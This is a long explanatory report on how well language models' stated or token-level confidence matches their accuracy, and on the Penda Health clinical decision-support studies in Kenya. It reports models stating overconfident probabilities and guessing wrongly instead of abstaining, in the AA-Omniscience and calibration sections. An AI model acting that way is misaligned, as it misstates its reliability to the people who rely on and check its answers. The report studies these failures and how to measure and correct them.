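Michigan could tell that the absence of an alert from the first Epic Sepsis Model was only weak evidence against sepsis because hospital records showed who had developed it. To check a language model's confidence in the same way, a tester first has to decide what event the confidence refers to. A sepsis score gives the probability of a defined illness within a set number of hours. If a chatbot answers a multiple-choice question and adds "90%", the event is clearly that its answer matches the key. Longer replies are harder to judge. If a reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. "90% sure" would then be accurate for each claim but far too high for the whole reply. A treatment plan may have no single outcome to check.

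Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured two probabilities separately in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. One is the probability that a particular answer is right. The other is the probability, judged before the model has proposed an answer, that it will answer the question correctly. If a model gets a question right in 20 of 30 attempts, the second probability should be 67%. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the timing of the request matters for the same reason, since the model's number can reflect its work on a problem only if it gives the number afterwards.

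### Four ways of obtaining confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the tester can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. Developers of commercial models often don't give outsiders these probabilities. The method also works poorly for free-text answers, because the model may split the probability of a right answer between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president."

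Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any chatbot. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 16 of 20 answers mean the same thing, the confidence is 80%. This takes 20 times as much computation as asking once, and a model that repeats the same mistake will score as highly confident. A model can also express doubt in words, by hedging or by answering "I don't know."

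Strictly speaking, a model states its confidence only when it gives a percentage or describes its confidence in words. Much of the research instead uses token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers, and results for one method may not hold for another.

### Expected calibration error, worked through

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give an example small enough to calculate by hand. In August 2026, they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. Thirteen turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model solved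 nine of the other 87, or about 10%.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Gap in points | Problems × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 | 2,003 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 | 1,079 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 54.8 | 932 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 45.0 | 360 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 90.0 | 90 |

The last column adds up to 4,464. Dividing by 87 problems gives an expected calibration error of 51.3 points, or 0.513.

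The model's stated chances added up to about 54 expected solutions, but it solved only 9 of the 87 problems. Stating 50% every time would have given it a better Brier score (0.25 instead of 0.351). The stated chances were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those 17.

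Nine successes are too few for precise figures. The selection of problems probably also exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that chooses problems by its own estimates will tend to choose those where its estimates are too high.

### How later training damaged calibration

Early results were more encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's token probabilities were well calibrated across many subjects, and calibration generally improved with model size.

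Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why confidence should be expected to match accuracy in a model that has only learned to predict text. The less probability the model gives to the words that actually come next, the more training penalizes it. If the model systematically gave its most likely outputs too much probability, lowering all those probabilities by the same factor would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error.

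Developers then train the model further to make it a helpful assistant, often by rewarding the replies that people prefer, and that pressure toward calibration weakens. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that, on part of a standard multiple-choice test, GPT-4's token probabilities were highly calibrated before this later training and significantly worse calibrated after it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences between replies was not.

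The damage can be largely reversed. Kadavath and colleagues did this for one such model on three tests by changing its *temperature*, a number that divides the model's log scores for the options before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 99% into 86%. This is the same as the slope adjustment for clinical scores, with b = 1/2.5 and no change to the intercept.

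### Recent measurements

In 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions involved mathematics or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model had no way to know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% each time would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

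The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it helps to compare each result with the score for stating the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. Stating 82.7% for every answer would have given it a score of 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.04. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for a constant 70.5%. The volunteer was therefore considerably better than the model at separating right answers from wrong ones, although this was only one person.

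In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight smaller open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on questions about X-rays and other medical scans. They measured confidence by how much 20 answers to the same question agreed, and found that every model was overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 65.1% of the time with an average confidence of 95.4%. The model with the smallest gap was right 61.8% of the time with an average confidence of 81.1%. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated, and changing the prompt, for instance to request step-by-step reasoning, did not consistently help.

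Recalibration helped much more. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression of correctness on confidence, using questions with known answers. It reduced the expected calibration error of medium-sized models' stated percentages on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042. The second figure somewhat understates the remaining error, which was 0.100 when measured with bands that each held the same number of answers. Like the recalibration of clinical scores, Platt scaling can't improve the ranking. On closed questions, the AUROC of one model's stated percentages was 0.522 both before and after, barely better than chance. To improve the ranking, the researchers had to add information about whether each answer depended on the image, which raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 points out of 100.

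In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found a similar pattern in text. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of the Arabic-adapted model Jais, answered 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. Confidence here means the token probability of the chosen option.

| | Right | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error after scaling | Temperature | AUROC |
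|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 94.8% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 8.7 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 91.6% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 10.9 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 61.1% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 3.4 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 61.8% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 5.7 | 0.579 |

Qwen gave its answers more than 99% confidence on 69% of the English questions, but only two thirds of those answers were right. Scaling confidence with a single temperature for each row removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. Qwen's confidence in English still helped identify questions it was likely to get right. Its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8% when it answered only the fifth of questions with the widest margin between its top two options.

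These results may not apply to stated percentages. Mariya cites a study of larger models on the same Arabic benchmark in which the models' reported confidence was negatively correlated with correctness.

### Low calibration error with useless confidence

A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 70% as its confidence in every answer has an expected calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, as does a risk score that gives every patient the average risk. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses such a case to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A user who acts only on answers above a fixed confidence threshold would accept every answer or none, so the stated confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

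After temperature scaling, Jais had a calibration error of only 0.042 in Arabic, but 98% of its answers had a confidence near 30%, about its average accuracy. Its confidence therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The confidence numbers ChatGPT gave for the conjectures were far too high, but they were of some use in deciding where to look first.

A constant confidence also stops being calibrated when the questions change. If the model that always states 70% is given harder questions and gets only 24% of them right, its calibration error rises from zero to 46 points. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on three sets of medical image questions. One model trained with an existing method called ConfTuner had a calibration error of 0.068 on the easiest set, 0.229 on the next and 0.360 on the hardest.

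*CALIBER* compares ConfTuner with the paper's own method for training another model, MedGemma, on the easiest set. ConfTuner had the lower calibration error (0.074, compared with 0.184), but the paper's method had a much higher AUROC (0.926, compared with 0.708) and a better Brier score. A hospital that looked only at calibration error would have picked the less useful system, so the paper reports all three measures together.

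### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, the confidence stated with the answer doesn't affect the reward. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that models' calibration can worsen under reinforcement learning.

One remedy is to include a scoring rule, such as the Brier score, in the training signal. Like a forecaster scored this way, the model then does best by stating its true success rate.

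Senoglu and colleagues trained image models to match their confidence to the share of right answers they gave when asked each question ten times. They also blacked out some images to teach the models to lower their confidence when the evidence was missing. For MedGemma, the average calibration error over the three sets of questions fell from 0.416 to 0.155, and the AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.693. But on the hardest set, where the model was right less than a quarter of the time, the AUROC stayed close to 0.5 with every method they tried.

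*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters can learn to match much larger ones in calibration. The comparison measures how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, so it doesn't show that the small model's percentages are accurate.

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, think that developers need different tests. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know." On these benchmarks, a model that guesses when it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know," so developers who compete on them have a reason to train models to guess.

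"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The same factor weights false positives in the formula for net benefit. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Testers can repeat the questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains when it should, without asking it to state a percentage.

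### Do current models abstain?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 difficult factual questions and instructs them to answer only if they are confident. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, although the instructions don't state the penalty. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy, 39%. But on 81% of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one. Only three of the 36 models had more right answers than wrong ones, so a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth.

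Models have since improved. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and its Gemini 4 Carbon to 11%. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. These figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, while Carbon answered about 5% wrongly and about 59% correctly. Fable is the better choice if the user can easily check its answers; otherwise Carbon is.

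Abstention is a limited test of calibration because it shows only whether a model declines to answer at roughly the right point. A model could abstain sensibly and still state 99% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time.

### When the model, the prompt or the users change

A developer can measure a model's calibration before release, but the same stated probability may correspond to a different accuracy in the next version. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares two OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. A doctor who had learned to discount GPT-3.5's confidence and did the same with GPT-4 would have underestimated GPT-4's accuracy.

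Newer models are not always better calibrated than older ones. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the Gemini 2.5 models. Settings also matter. GPT-5's Brier score was worse at low reasoning effort (0.141) than at the standard level (0.117).

Small changes to a question or its scoring can have large effects. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse. Mariya tried three ways of ending the prompt for Qwen. With two of them, Qwen put all of its probability on the option letters, but with the third it put only 26% there. Counting Arabic letters along with Latin ones changed Jais's chosen answer on 35% of the Arabic questions, though it hardly changed accuracy or calibration error.

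A new group of users can ask different questions or use a different language. Qwen needed a temperature of 8.7 for the English exam and 10.9 for the Arabic one, so a hospital that applied the English correction to the Arabic questions would leave the model overconfident. Mariya warns against blaming the language, because the exams also differ in subject and difficulty, but the hospital would need a new correction whatever the cause. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict which questions it could answer. Its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but far too low on a story-completion task.

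Repeating a public benchmark is not enough to detect such changes, partly because benchmarks change too. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its test to remove the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

Checking calibration in actual use requires a record of which answers turned out to be right. Hospitals could check EuroSCORE's predictions for years because they record deaths anyway, but there is no comparable record for chatbots. The developer knows which version produced an answer but usually not whether the answer was right. A doctor may find out weeks later but have no reason to report it. Complaints would be a biased substitute because they leave out errors nobody noticed.

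Grading answers also takes a lot of work. A precise calibration curve for a clinical score requires 200 events. If one for a language model requires 200 wrong answers, someone must grade about 2,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, and in principle repeat the work for each new version, prompt or group of users. Another language model can do the grading, as in Jackson and colleagues' test, but Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

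American guidance requires banks to have their models independently validated against outcomes and to keep monitoring them, according to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a paper largely from a company that builds a rival kind of model. A hospital could do a modest version of this by having clinicians grade a random sample of a chatbot's answers regularly and after every known change to the model or the prompt.

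## How people act on a language model's confidence

A hospital could grade samples of a chatbot's answers to learn how often it is right when it states 90% confidence. But most users never see a percentage. They read a fluent explanation and decide how far to believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The researchers showed 122 American adults a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the token probabilities behind the answers, which the participants could not see.

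| Model and questions | AUROC, model's probabilities | AUROC, readers | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exams | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| PaLM 2, exams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Readers mostly overestimated how reliable the answers were. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions from all levels of model confidence, so the trivia model was right on only 63% of them, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Anyone who expected its usual performance would have been too confident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, when the model's own probabilities separated the two fairly well.

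In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models wrote explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, and also when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them spot errors: their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence. This is direct evidence that longer explanations create unjustified confidence, at least among laypeople.

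Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's token probability. Readers' AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration improved for all three models. The researchers fitted the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" to the same data, which slightly inflates the result.

Matching the wording to the model's probability helped participants in the exam experiments judge the model, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Decision theory predicts this, because learning that an answer is doubtful does not help someone who has no better alternative. A doctor who can order a test or call a colleague might gain more from the same warning.

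### Hedged answers to medical questions

Participants in another experiment could search the internet as an alternative. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers presented as coming from an invented search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. In two of those groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

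| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

(The group without AI sometimes arrived at the same answer independently.)

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the evidence for this is weaker than these results suggest.

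People were most accurate without the AI, though mainly because it was wrong half the time. When it was right, unhedged answers raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%, and when it was wrong, they lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0%. With the same gains and losses, the AI would have raised overall accuracy if it had been right more than about 75% of the time.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right. Hedges helped by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those rough figures held for other systems, random hedging would reduce accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the break-even point would be about 57%. To be useful in an accurate system,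 hedges would have to appear mostly on wrong answers, which requires the system's confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

As part of this extra care, participants in the first-person group checked hedged answers more often than unhedged ones. They reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, both far below the 93% among people without the AI. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), which gives a company a commercial reason to leave them out.

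### Phrases, percentages and highlighted words

Small differences in phrasing may have large effects. In a trivia experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". They also relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which hardly expresses confidence. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so only the large differences mean much.

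A percentage should leave less room for interpretation than words do, but none of the studies described here compared a percentage with a phrase that means the same thing. Microsoft's design guidance cites Kim's experiment in support of first-person hedges and includes "I am 60% confident that…" among its examples, but the experiment tested only hedges expressed in words.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested numerical uncertainty scores. Its 192 participants answered eight medical questions, chosen to be too hard for most laypeople, with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability.

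None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays left agreement unchanged but made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step also led people to do less checking of their own, such as searching the internet or opening the links provided. Perhaps the display made their own checking feel unnecessary.

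The three displays differed in the source of their scores as well as in detail. The word highlights used token probabilities, which can be low merely because several synonyms would fit, while the other displays used scores the model stated itself. The researchers also deliberately kept scores that were overconfident on wrong answers, as real scores often are. The experiment is therefore a fair test of displays a developer could install today, but it doesn't show how people would respond to accurate scores.

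*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the confidence an AI displayed. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time but feels 80% sure. An AI that always displays 90% confidence will tend to increase this overconfidence, while one that displays 70% will tend to reduce it.

### Learning to discount an overconfident model

Moore (2026) reports in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that language models' stated confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. This overconfidence would matter less if users learned to discount it, as people do with a boastful friend.

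Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn to correct for an AI's misstated confidence under favorable conditions. Their 200 online participants watched colored dots move for a second, then saw which color an AI thought had more dots and how confident it was. They said whether they thought the AI was right and found out immediately. There were equal numbers of each color, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. For one group, the AI was so overconfident that an answer given with 70% confidence was more likely to be wrong than right. These participants judged the AI correctly 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% in the last ten. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end.

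The researchers could describe this learning with the intercept-and-slope formula that statisticians use to recalibrate a risk score. After each round, the participant adjusts the intercept (general trust in the AI) and the slope (sensitivity to its confidence) in proportion to the error just made. Most people learned to adjust when the AI was consistently overconfident or underconfident, but 44% failed to learn the pattern when higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

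A clinician would have a much harder task. An ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence in this experiment to judge 97% of its answers correctly. Its AUROC was above 0.99, while the real models in the 2024 experiments had about 0.75. The error in the AI's confidence was also the same throughout, whereas Moore found that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so no single discount is right for all tasks. A clinician may also wait weeks to find out whether an answer was right, or never find out.

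None of these experiments was designed to study clinicians. Clinicians have taken part in experiments with wrong advice from language models, and a few radiology residents have seen an AI's risk estimates for fictional patients. But a hedge from a chatbot could affect clinicians more or less than it affects laypeople, because clinicians know more and can check more but have less time.

### A language model that reviews every visit

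The best evidence from real clinics is about warnings that state no probability. Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' work for mistakes. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it.

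In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and returns one of three colors.

- Green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
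- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

This resembles the tiered drug alerts that some hospitals use. Red marks problems where harm is likely or would be severe, so a clinician can't tell from a red warning how likely something is to be wrong. Penda sets the threshold with definitions and examples in the model's instructions. At first, red warnings appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red for missing vital signs.

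Timing also mattered. Penda initially considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Drug alerts that interrupt a doctor who has already chosen a drug may fail for a similar reason. Clinicians also sat waiting in case a warning was coming, so the green checkmark was added late in the process.

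### From ignored warnings to heeded ones

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. For the other half, the software recorded its warnings without showing them, as in the Yale kidney trial. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of at least one section was still red.

At the start, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the pop-ups made almost no difference. Some clinicians were ignoring them, and others may not have seen them in time because the software had slowed as more people used it. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, it also had respected colleagues promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how their "left in red" rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among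 the others.

Nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from the faster software and how much from the coaching and comparisons. The measure is also weak because a clinician can turn a red warning green by writing a fuller note without treating the patient differently. But clinicians do seem to have learned something, since the share of visits in which any first check returned red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and did not fall without it.

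To measure errors, 108 physicians rated 5,666 visits from the written record without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%. In the first month, before the coaching, visits with the tool had only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance.

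Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. Longer notes probably matter most for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, and are a less convincing explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions.

The ratings can also be used to check the colors themselves, much as researchers check a risk score against outcomes.

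| Share of visits with a rated error | Final color red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Investigations | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For three of the four categories, red visits had the most errors and green ones the fewest. For investigations, the color did not predict errors. Physicians found an error in one in three visits with a green checkmark for treatment, so a clinician who took green to mean there were no errors would often be mistaken.

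Patients did not report clearly better results. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (P = 0.23), and only about 39% of patients had outcome data. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), presumably because they got the medicine they wanted. The typical visit was about three minutes longer with the tool.

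The safety reports include two deaths that reviewers judged potentially preventable. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool, so the red warnings were hidden. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool, but this was in the first month, when warnings did not appear reliably.

### The randomized trial

A trial with more thorough follow-up began four days after the roll-out ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians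 had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, failure was more common with the tool. The difference between the two results probably arose because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% in the other. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

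Experts again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. This result is the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But when the researchers checked specific decisions, they found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever, in malaria prescriptions or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

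A panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. That is a much better response than most drug alerts get, but the panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Only 4% of the warnings were unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so in most of those cases the clinician must have failed to follow good advice fully.

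Unlike in the roll-out, nobody offered incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain the modest results. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used it in the spring and kept what they had learned. There was little room for improvement, since only 2% of patients treated without the tool had a treatment failure.

A 14-day outcome can also miss rare but important successes. Njeri, a clinical officer quoted by Michigan Public (2026), credits the tool with helping to catch an infant's heart defect: "That child would have just gone home." A defect like this might not cause obvious trouble within two weeks, though a single case can't show that the tool improves care on average. Agweyu and colleagues report that reliably detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

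### Trials that nobody has run

Neither Penda study followed patients for longer than about two weeks or clinicians for more than about three months. Clinicians made fewer initial mistakes during the roll-out, so the tool may teach them something lasting. Agweyu's team raises the possibility that they may also come to depend on it and get worse at working without it. Only years of follow-up, including periods with the tool switched off, could distinguish these effects. Chat records are a poor substitute because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users type next but mostly leave out what users believe and later decide.

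The evidence on hedges and percentages does not come from clinics. Neither Penda study varied how the model expressed its confidence, and no trial seems to have done so with clinicians treating real patients. Such a trial could randomize clinicians to see red warnings alone, with a percentage, or with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

A trial comparing two warning formats would not need 100,000 patients if it measured how clinicians respond. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of warnings that clinicians follow fully would take roughly 1,100 warnings per format, and more in practice, because one clinician's responses tend to resemble each other. Collecting enough warnings would be easy at Penda, which has more than 1,000 visits a day, since over a third of visits in the roll-out produced a red warning. Having experts judge whether each response was right would be harder but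 necessary, because a format that made clinicians obey every warning, even wrong ones, would score well if compliance were the only measure.
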